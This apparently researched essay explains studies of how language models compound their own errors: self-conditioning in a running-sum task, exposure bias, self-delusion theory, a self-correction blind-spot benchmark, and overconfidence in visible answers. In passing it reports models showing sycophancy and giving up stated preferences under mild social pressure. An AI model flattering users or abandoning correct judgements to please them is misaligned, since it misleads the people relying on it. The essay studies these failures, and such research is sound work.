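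The closest counterpart to GPT-4's invented flight comes from *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025). The researchers gave models a list of connections between points and asked whether the points could be coloured so that no two connected points had the same colour. In its chain of thought, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sometimes relied on a connection that wasn't on the list. This ruled out colourings that were allowed, and could lead the model to conclude that a solvable problem had no solution. DeepSeek-R1 invented the connection before giving its final answer, whereas GPT-4 invented the flight from K to G after writing "Yes".

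## A running sum with planted errors, and why models imitate their own mistakes

GPT-4 gave a wrong answer and, a few words later, invented a flight that supported it. On longer tasks, such as keeping accounts or repairing a large program, a model may write hundreds of steps, each of which becomes part of the context for the next. Such tasks are difficult even if a mistake at one step doesn't affect later steps, because the small chances of error add up.

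Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever came before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing $t$ steps without an error is then $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made an argument of this kind in his slides for a debate in March 2023, one of which had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means that the model writes one token at a time.)

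Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from similar assumptions and ask how long a task can be if the model is to complete it with probability $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and solving for the length $H$ gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model has an even chance of success ($s = 0.5$) on a task of about 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 steps at $p = 0.999$. Less than one percentage point of extra accuracy per step therefore lets it handle a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. LeCun drew a pessimistic conclusion on his slide, but Sinha and colleagues point out that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long ones.

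Neither assumption has to hold. A model that catches its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, and a model whose mistakes make further mistakes more likely will do worse. Sinha and colleagues found that many models do worse, even on a very easy task.

### Adding up numbers from a list

The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the user sends one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. The dictionary stays in the context and the user chooses the words, so the model needs no outside knowledge or planning.

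Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. If a model replies 75 instead of 57 and then subtracts 64 to get 11, the 75 counts as an error but the 11 doesn't. So carrying an old mistake forward doesn't by itself lower a model's score.

The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), all without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest answered the first turn almost perfectly. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce a mistake in about half of runs by that point, but the models' accuracy on individual updates fell as the task went on.

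First-turn accuracy somewhat overstates the models' ability, because the total starts at zero and they only have to look up a number and copy it. Sinha and colleagues therefore tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When the user supplied the numbers and the model kept the running total, accuracy declined slowly but stayed well above accuracy on the full task. Models seem to have difficulty keeping the total up to date while also looking up numbers.

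### Why the errors have to be planted

A rising error rate doesn't show that earlier mistakes cause later ones. The context also gets longer, and models often do worse with long contexts whatever they contain. In ordinary conversations, the difficulty of the topic can also affect the error rate.

On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5 answered wrongly in 38.6% of turns after a wrong answer, but in only 6.3% of turns after a correct one. For the other four models, the error rate after a wrong answer was 1.9 to 4.2 times the rate after a correct one.

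Some of this gap would appear even if earlier answers had no influence on later ones. Suppose that half of the conversations are about easy conditions, where a model errs in 5% of turns, and half are about hard ones, where it errs in 45%. Most wrong answers would then come from the hard conversations, so the model would err in 41% of turns after a wrong answer and in 20% after a correct one, a ratio of about two. GPT-5's ratio of six would need a sharper division between easy and hard topics, but we can't rule that out from the figures alone.

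Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem by writing the errors themselves. They replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of the totals would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the history has the same number of turns and the same kind of content, so any difference in accuracy between versions must come from the errors. If accuracy still declines from the start when no errors are planted, the cause is something else, such as context length.

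Even with a completely correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further when the researchers planted errors in the history, and the more errors they planted, the further it fell. They call the effect of these errors self-conditioning.

Larger models were less affected by length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also dropped as the share of planted errors rose, so size removed the effect of length over these 100 turns without removing self-conditioning. According to one of the paper's captions, self-conditioning even gets worse with size. That is harder to judge, because a model that starts close to 100% has more accuracy to lose.

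Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a side effect of in-context learning, a useful ability that lets language models pick up a task from examples in their context. The prompt for the running sum includes a few worked examples. But a history full of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and a model that continues the pattern will produce more wrong totals. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help. Sinha and colleagues see the same tendency behind hallucination snowballing.

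### Whose mistakes does the model imitate?

The experiment doesn't establish what the name "self-conditioning" suggests, that the errors matter because they are the model's own. Sinha and colleagues planted errors only in the model's turns and didn't test the same mistakes from another speaker. If the user had announced the totals for 99 turns, many of them wrong, and then asked the model for the next one, accuracy might have fallen just as much. The planted totals weren't really the model's own either, since the researchers wrote them. The results are therefore equally consistent with a general tendency to imitate whatever is in the context and a specific tendency for the model to imitate its own words.

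Models also repeat behaviour unrelated to arithmetic. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) describes a test in which LLaMA-3.1-Instruct received the same question after different earlier behaviour. The model tended to repeat what it had done before. This tendency was weak for hallucination and stronger for refusing requests and for sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). The researchers chose questions on which the model's behaviour varied, so the effect is probably smaller for questions it nearly always answers the same way.

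The weak result for hallucinations is a reason not to generalise from the running sum. In the running-sum task, every reply is a number in a fixed format, and up to 99 earlier replies can set the pattern. A single false statement about history gives a model much less of a pattern to follow when it answers a question about chemistry.

### Agents and ordinary conversations

To see whether self-conditioning matters outside their artificial task, Sinha and colleagues looked at failed attempts by AI agents, models that take actions with tools. The attempts came from three tests: GAIA, which sets research questions; ALFWorld, which sets household tasks in a text-based world; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They searched other researchers' existing notes on why each attempt failed, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that this happened in roughly 20% of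 the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop. In one WebShop attempt, the agent kept rewriting its search and paging through irrelevant results.

These figures are shares of the failures, not of all attempts. They also depend on the researchers' reading of the notes, which the researchers admit involves subjective judgement. An agent that can't find a suitable product might keep rewording its search even if its earlier searches had no influence on it, and nobody changed the agents' histories to test this.

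Other researchers have changed conversation histories. In one example from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. With its earlier reply in the context, the model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Without that reply, the model wrote correct code.

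Huang and colleagues used another model to check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for harmful carry-over of this sort, and it flagged 104. They then took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, replaced all earlier replies in those conversations with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The checking model flagged none of the new replies.

That result is unsurprising, since a model can't carry over a setting from code that is no longer there, but it does show that length alone didn't cause the carry-over. Huang and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which the user revealed each maths problem bit by bit and the models often guessed at missing details and then kept their guesses. The models solved more problems when their earlier replies were removed, but this recovered only part of the accuracy that models lose when a problem arrives in pieces.

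A larger experiment suggests that a model's earlier replies help it about as often as they hurt it, depending on the task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models tasks split across several user messages, then replayed those messages with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. It rose by 0.223 on tasks that required commands to other software, but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where an earlier draft of the code is presumably useful. Without its earlier replies, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower on average, while the other four models scored higher.

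On the tasks with a right or wrong outcome, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even with greedy decoding.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task in a single message. In 151 of these, at least one replacement improved the score. But the researchers had chosen conversations with poor results and tried about six replacements in each, so regression to the mean alone would produce some improvements. Rerunning the conversations unchanged would show how many. Since "Acknowledged" replaces true and false statements alike, these experiments measure the influence of earlier replies in general, and only planted errors can isolate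 the influence of mistakes.

### What helps

Reasoning removed the effect of planted errors in the running sum. With their reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the earlier totals was wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it may weaken the models' tendency to continue the context in the most likely way. Alternatively, the chain of thought may let the model work on each new turn independently, because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns and leaves only the totals. The researchers read some of the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer to the earlier totals.

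To find a running total without using the earlier ones, a model has to add up the numbers for all the words so far, which models can do if they reason first. In a separate test with many words in one turn, DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100 words and GPT-5 more than 2,100, whereas the large models that answered directly failed beyond six. If the Qwen3 models recalculated everything, they avoided using the wrong totals without necessarily noticing that they were wrong. Their scores would also be harder to interpret, because after a wrong total, the correct sum of all the numbers differs from a correct update of the previous reply.

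Gemma3 models that Sinha and colleagues merely prompted to think step by step still became less accurate as planted errors increased. These models are hard to compare with the reasoning models. The prompted models stopped reasoning when their earlier turns contained no reasoning, so the researchers had to write artificial reasoning for those turns, with errors in it. The reasoning models therefore differed in both their training and the contents of their histories, and we can't tell from this experiment which difference protected them.

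Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context, and the fewer turns they kept, the longer it went without mistakes. This works because the running sum needs only the last total and the next word. Shortening the history would hurt performance on tasks where something from the beginning matters later, and it can't correct the last total if that is wrong.

The researchers also told models to check their previous total in each turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, but their checks took so much text that they filled the context sooner, and their performance then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models' performance barely changed, and they often made mistakes while checking, including arithmetic errors. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

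### A counter that stays wrong

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) shows a simpler way a model's mistake can persist. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a line that included a count of the records so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 lines, and none in another 8,000 on a second computer.

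In a follow-up, Serval raised the count in one of the model's own lines, around the hundredth record, to ten above the true number. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still ten too high at least 16 records later. In another 20 runs, each later message from the user began with the true count, and the model returned to the correct number within one or two lines every time.

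By Sinha and colleagues' measure, the model made no new mistakes after the change, because it added one correctly each time. Serval therefore shows that an error can survive in the history, but not that it makes further errors more likely. The task also requires the model to continue from its previous count, as a clerk who trusted the last line of a ledger would. The counter may have stayed so accurate before the change, while the running sum failed, because adding one is far easier than looking up a number and adding it.

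The reminders show that the model doesn't always give its own earlier line priority over the user's message. But they don show whether it would also continue from another speaker's wrong count, because the user's number was correct, came with every message and was labelled "last valid counter". Serval didn't test this by putting the same wrong count in a user's message.

Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, which caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. When every message also included the true count, there were no errors. In a third version, the model received the true count only once, just after its first mistake, and this was less reliable. Among the 15 runs with a mistake, five never recovered, four recovered and stayed correct until the end, and four recovered but went wrong again later. One more recovered only briefly, and in the last the mistake came too close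 to the end to judge. The model's wrong lines remained in the context, and in some runs it continued from them.

Serval also found errors that self-conditioning can't explain. The model became worse at recognising records it had already processed late in the task, even in runs with no earlier mistakes. On one computer, it made three such errors in a total of 2,682 steps before step 200, and five in 385 steps afterwards. The numbers are small, but they suggest that long tasks also become harder for other reasons.

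### Training on other people's text

Researchers were discussing a related problem, a mismatch between training and use usually called exposure bias, long before chat models existed. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of a text that somebody else wrote. Even if it predicts the wrong token, it gets the real one before predicting the next. In use, the model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes.

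Two groups proposed remedies in 2015. Samy Bengio and colleagues sometimes replaced the real previous token with the model's prediction, and did so more often as training went on. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model on its own output. Sinha and colleagues describe the aim as teaching the model to correct earlier mistakes rather than add to them.

Exposure bias could explain why a model does badly after a mistake, if its training included little text containing mistakes. In that case, more varied training text should reduce the problem. But another difficulty would remain even for a model that predicted human text perfectly.

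### One's own choice as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this difficulty with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told where the prize is. A model learns from many records of the expert's choices, but the records don't include what the expert was told.

In the paper, the expert is always right. Suppose instead that she is right 90% of the time, and that the prize is equally likely to be in either box. A model that watches her pick box 1 should conclude, by Bayes' rule, that the prize is probably there:

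$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{pick 1}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

Now the model has to imitate the expert without information about where the prize is. In the records she picked each box half the time, so the model picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, the same calculation gives a 0.9 probability that it will find the prize. Picking box 2 would have given the same probability. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

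The error is to treat the choice as an observation. The expert's choice is evidence because the position of the prize influenced it, but nothing about the prize influenced the model's choice. In the theory of causation, such a choice is an intervention, written with the "do" operator. An intervention can affect what happens next but gives no information about what came before, so the probability stays where it was:

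$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{pick 1})) = 0.5$$

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having chosen that box. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the brain's motor system, which, according to one hypothesis, sends a copy of its commands to the sensory system. The brain can then tell movements it caused from those it didn't, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. Treating a choice as an intervention completely discounts it as evidence, like giving an image no weight as a childhood memory because one made it up in a laboratory.

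### How a model can get stuck on a bad choice

Opening a box would end the confusion at once. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a case with less clear feedback, using five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best, and chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates her for 20 rounds without knowing which machine is best.

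Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on an ordinary machine as on the best one, so this is evidence against machine 3. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice is evidence for machine 3, because the expert picks a machine six times as often when it is the best. Together, the choice and the loss double the odds that machine 3 is the best, raising the probability from 20% to 33%. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, only the loss counts, and the probability falls to about 8%.

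The simulations followed this pattern. When the model conditioned on its own choices, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one, it chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines at first and settled on the best one in all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why losing didn't correct the mistake.

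### From slot machines to language models

The first token of GPT-4's answer about 10733 was a choice of this kind. People who write that a number isn't prime have usually checked, so in human text a "No" is good evidence that the number has factors. GPT-4 produced its "No" before doing any calculation. If it then treats that "No" as it would a human writer's, we would expect it to give factors next.

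This explanation fits the running sum less well. Ortega and colleagues point out that the delusion disappears if the context already reveals what the expert knows. In the running sum, the context includes the dictionary and all the words, so nothing needed to work out the correct total is hidden.

But the writer's reliability is hidden. Ortega and colleagues allow the hidden information to be anything about the speaker, such as an intention or an emotional state, so the theory extends to carefulness. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of such transcripts come from careful writers, who get 1% of totals wrong, and half from careless ones, who get 30% wrong. After ten correct totals, a good predictor assigns about a 2% probability to the next one being wrong. If that total is wrong, the probability for the following one rises to 15%, and after another wrong total it rises to 29%.

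This is correct as a prediction about a stranger's text, but it is harmful when the model is producing its own totals, because it makes mistakes it could have avoided. The example also fits the finding that larger models still self-condition, since a better predictor would recognise a careless writer more reliably. This explanation remains an interpretation, because Sinha and colleagues didn't check whether anything inside the models corresponds to a careless writer.

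### Teaching a model to disregard its choices

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do and then acts on its own choice. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what she would have done at that point. Training raises the probability of her choice, but the model's own choice stays in the history. In the example with the two boxes, the model's own picks would be right only half the time, so over many rounds it would learn to give them no weight. Ordinary prediction is enough for learning how the environment responds, such as whether a box contains a prize.

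The method needs an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes during training. Recorded text can't replace her, because once the model chooses differently from the writer of a document, the rest of the document no longer continues what the model did. A larger collection doesn't solve this, even if it includes a document that begins with the model's choice, because its writer may have known different things. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

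They add that a model which both reads and writes text would have to learn two versions of every token, one for when someone else produced it and one for when the model did. A history of three tokens with two possible values each would then have 64 cases instead of eight.

A model also shouldn't discount everything it writes. In the box example it picks at random, so its choice contains no information, but in a calculation it needs to build on earlier steps. It should weigh an earlier statement by how reliable the process behind it was, giving little weight to a guessed "No" and a good deal to a careful addition.

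In a chat, the role markers give a model some of the information it needs to distinguish its own words from the user's. If training taught a model to use them as Ortega and colleagues recommend, a wrong total in its own turn should influence its next answer less than the same total in the user's turn. If the model instead treats its own turns as written by an informed or careless writer, the wrong total would not have less influence in its own turn.

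## The same error in the model's turn and in the user's turn

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistakes in the model's turn and in the user's turn, a comparison that Sinha and colleagues' experiment didn't include. The 14 open models in the main test, which don't reason before answering, recovered from a mistake much less often when it was in their own turn. We would expect the opposite if they gave their own words less weight, as Ortega and colleagues recommend.

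### One plus one is three

In Tsui's simplest example, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's turn already begins with "The answer is 3." The model could correct this, but it ends its turn without adding anything. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and "The answer is 3." The model replies that this is wrong and the answer is 2, and suggests checking with a calculator or counting blocks.

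The model evidently knows enough to correct the error. Tsui calls the share of this ability that a model loses when the error stands in its own turn the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}$$

Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the model still reaches the right final answer. If a model does so 30% of the time when the error is in its own turn and 80% of the time when it is in the user's, the blind spot is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 62.5%. A blind spot of zero means that accuracy is the same in both cases, and a negative value means that the model recovers better from errors in its own turn.

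Because the blind spot is measured as a ratio, a small difference in accuracy can produce a large blind spot. On the hardest of Tsui's three tests, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 18% of the errors in the user's turn and 2% of those in its own, which is a blind spot of 89% but a gap of only 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot on the easiest test, 57%, but a larger gap of 57 points, with accuracies of 99.7% for errors in the user's turn and 42.7% for those in its own.

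### Results for 14 models

The easiest test has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. The second has 1,313 school maths problems with worked solutions, and GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each solution. The third has 448 harder maths problems with real mistakes made by language models other than the ones Tsui tested. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models in per cent.

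| Test | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School maths | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. Models differed widely, especially on the trivial questions, where Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%. Four of the models were also tested on logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, where the average blind spot was 62.8%, so the problem isn't confined to arithmetic.

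The test requires writing the beginning of the model's turn, which most companies that sell access to closed models don't let customers do. Tsui could therefore include only two closed models, both from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Adding the word "Wait"

The last column of the table shows what happened when Tsui wrote "Wait" after the error in the model's turn and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

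In ordinary writing, "Wait" often comes just before a correction, so it suggests that something is wrong. It is also an awkward place for the model to stop. Every question in the benchmark includes an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots. Qwen3-14B can work with its reasoning mode on or off. When the error was in its own turn, its average accuracy was 11.7% without reasoning, 84.3% with reasoning, and 86.8% without reasoning but with "Wait" added. Reasoning models often produce such a word themselves. QwQ-32B started with "Wait" after about three-quarters of the errors in the two maths tests.

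### Role or position?

Moving the error from the user's turn to the model's also changes what the model has to do next. After a user's message, the model has to write a new reply about the question, but after "The answer is 3" in its own turn, the reply already looks complete, and the most probable next token may be the one that ends the turn. The model may therefore fail to correct the error because it stops writing, regardless of how much weight it gives its own words.

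Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate role from position in the conversation, and claims only an effect of conversational role, not of authorship.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept more of the situation constant. They put a false intermediate step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's own reasoning. Every version ended with the same instruction to check the reasoning and point out any mistake. Some versions repeated the false step before this instruction, in a user message, in the output of a calculator tool, or in a block of stored notes labelled as memory. Another model judged whether the answer explicitly called the step wrong.

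In the maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the false step when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It pointed out the step in 60% of cases when a user message repeated it and in 87% when the memory block did. Across nine models and three kinds of problem, at least one of the external roles led to a significant improvement in 10 of the 12 combinations tested.

Repeating a false step draws attention to it, which alone might explain the result. Chen and colleagues therefore also repeated the step in the same place but inside the model's own reasoning. For Qwen2.5-72B, this raised the rate by only seven percentage points. Tags that set the repeated step apart without naming a role raised it from 17% to 40%, and the memory block raised it to 70%. Part of the benefit thus came from separating the step from the surrounding text, and part from the role. Each figure comes from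 only 30 problems, so the exact shares are uncertain.

However, the models' final answers hardly improved. The models often worked out the correct result without mentioning the false step, which Chen and colleagues counted as a failure. In their experiment, the role mainly affected whether a model said that something was wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, pointed out the error every time, whichever role the error appeared under.

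General warnings didn't help. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it pointed out the false step in 3% of cases, compared with 17% after the ordinary instruction to check. Thomas and Bulevich's warning to older adults also didn't help them find their mistakes.

Chen and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false step from its own reasoning in 83% of cases, but from any external role in at most 3%. In the main experiment, the model pointed out the false step in 17% of cases, and the 83% is exactly the remainder. It may therefore include answers in which the model reached the right result without pointing out the false step, which would exaggerate the contrast. The low rate for external roles also depended on the instructions, rising from 3% to 70% when the researchers told the model to treat the memory block as true and not to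 verify it.

### Few examples of corrected mistakes

Tsui thinks models rarely correct their own turns because their training data contains few examples of self-correction. After a model's initial training on text, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations, whose answers tend to be polished. Zhang and colleagues had suspected the same gap.

To check, Tsui counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in training datasets. In five datasets meant for ordinary chat models, the median example contained none. In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts probably exaggerate the difference, because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers and words like "however" often don't introduce a correction.

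Fine-tuning is a more direct test. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. The next table shows the results before and after training, in per cent.

| Test | Accuracy, user's turn | Accuracy, model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trivial questions | 79.7 → 67.8 | 13.6 → 61.9 | 83 → 9 |
| School maths | 65.2 → 55.6 | 1.9 → 36.3 | 97 → 35 |
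| Harder maths | 18.1 → 29.5 | 2.0 → 23.2 | 89 → 21 |

On average the blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with maths, so the model must have learned a general habit rather than the answers to this sort of problem. But on two of the three tests the model also became worse at correcting errors in the user's turn, which by itself makes the blind spot smaller. If its accuracy on those errors had stayed the same, the blind spot would have been 22% for the trivial questions and 44% for school maths, which still leaves most of the improvement.

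The experiment shows that examples of correction can reduce the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such examples caused it, because long reasoning traces also teach a model to keep writing when it could stop. Based on a further comparison, Tsui attributes a large share of the reduction to the corrections themselves. However, the solutions left in that comparison's training data still ruled out wrong options one at a time, which is much like correcting a mistake.

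### Changing the role inside the model

Tsui also looked for a trace of the conversational role in the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. For every school maths problem, Tsui recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference over all $N$ problems gives a direction:

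$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{model's turn}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user's turn}}\right)$$

If this direction represents the role, subtracting a multiple of it while the model processes an error in its own turn should make the model treat the error more like a user's. For Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting three times $d$ raised accuracy on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random direction of the same length left accuracy at 1.9%, and adding a multiple of $d$ reduced it to zero. Subtracting the direction also improved accuracy on the other two tests.

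This is good evidence that some difference inside the model between the two roles affects whether it corrects an error. That difference explains only part of the gap, since Llama's accuracy was 65.2% when the error was really in the user's turn. The effect on Qwen2.5-7B was smaller at this strength, with a rise from 19.0% to 31.4% on school maths and no clear difference from a random direction on the trivial questions. Tsui tried the method only on these two small models.

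The direction may also represent position in the conversation. With stronger steering, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before it corrected the error, as if a user's message had just ended. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

### Mistakes the models really made

The 64.5% comes from planted errors, which let researchers use mistakes that the model is able to recognise. But a model's own mistakes are likely to be hard for it to recognise, so, as Tsui points out, the figure doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use.

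Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in the user's turn. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the problem set, so they had the knowledge to correct at least that many. For the rest, we can't tell whether they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

Even the small share may not be due to the change of role. The collection included only errors that the model had failed to correct in its own turn, so its accuracy there was zero by definition. A model will sometimes succeed on another try, for the same reason that unusually low ratings tend to rise the next time. A better comparison would give the model a second try with the error still in its own turn.

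Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected far more of its own false claims, but they had asked it about each claim directly. How often a model corrects itself also depends on which mistakes it makes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that the stronger model's remaining errors were harder to fix.

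### Keeping an answer that is still visible

Letting the model finish its turn before asking for a final answer helps separate role from position. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using questions about the latitude of cities. They might ask Google's Gemma 3 12B whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. A second message then gave the model advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank. In half of the trials the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

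The model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model never changed its answer.

Some of these changes happen by chance, because the software picked answers at random according to their probabilities. A model that gives one option a 60% chance will sometimes pick it first and the other option later. A visible answer could prevent such switches without making the model more confident, so Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence, using the probabilities that the model gave to the two options. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, confidence matched accuracy almost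 perfectly, so the rise made the model overconfident.

It helps that the researchers took the measure from these probabilities rather than asking the model how sure it was. Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the probabilities followed correctness, whereas the confidence a model states in words mostly reflected how ready it was to commit to an answer.

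The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The effect therefore depended on the answer's stated source, so mere repetition of text in the context can't explain it.

By Ortega and colleagues' standard, Gemma did the opposite of what it should have. It became more confident after seeing its own choice, which isn't new evidence, and gave little or no weight to the other model's answer, which would be new evidence if that model did better than chance.

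Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. The first tested whether the model was copying its first answer without rereading the question. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even, a question the model always got right, and put the wrong answer in its turn. The model changed this answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was visible. The second tested whether the model relied more on text in its context than on facts it had to recall from training. The earlier answer influenced the model about as strongly when the questions were about invented cities whose latitudes the researchers had listed in the prompt.

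The test with even numbers is also relevant to Tsui's results. The model usually dropped an error planted in its own turn, perhaps because a new message asked for a final answer and the model couldn't just stop. But some of those messages also advised against the wrong answer, so the rate at which the model dropped the error isn't directly comparable with Tsui's.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible. Kumaran and colleagues compare this with experiments on people. In one, participants judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates leaned towards their first judgement. Researchers can't hide a person's own choice from her as they can from a model, so the human experiments have no equivalent of the "xx" trials.

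### Too much weight on opposing advice

A model that favours its own answer might be expected to resist criticism. Gemma was in fact too easily persuaded. To see by how much, suppose that it is 80% confident in its answer and that an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

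so it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average by 2.58 times as much as the rule required. A fall of that size in the example would leave it at about 37%, and it would switch. When the advice agreed with its answer, its confidence rose by only slightly more than it should have.

Gemma even followed useless advice. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a question with two options is no better than a coin flip and shouldn't change anyone's mind. Yet Gemma usually abandoned a hidden answer after such advice if its confidence in that answer had been below 77%.

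Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. A general tendency to please doesn't explain the result well, because the model should then have given too much weight to agreeing advice as well. The model also overreacted to opposing advice when it could see its first answer. After the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing that answer, the model still reacted twice as strongly as it should have.

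This is compatible with Tsui's results, where models readily rejected a user's errors, because a model can check that 1 + 1 isn't 3 but can't work out the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. The adviser's stated accuracy was also a reason to take the advice seriously.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar mix of firmness and compliance. The researchers asked 15 models to choose between two responses, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Many models reliably corrected the false claim but gave up the same preferences under mild social pressure, so they can't have complied because they lost track of what they had chosen.

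### Newer models

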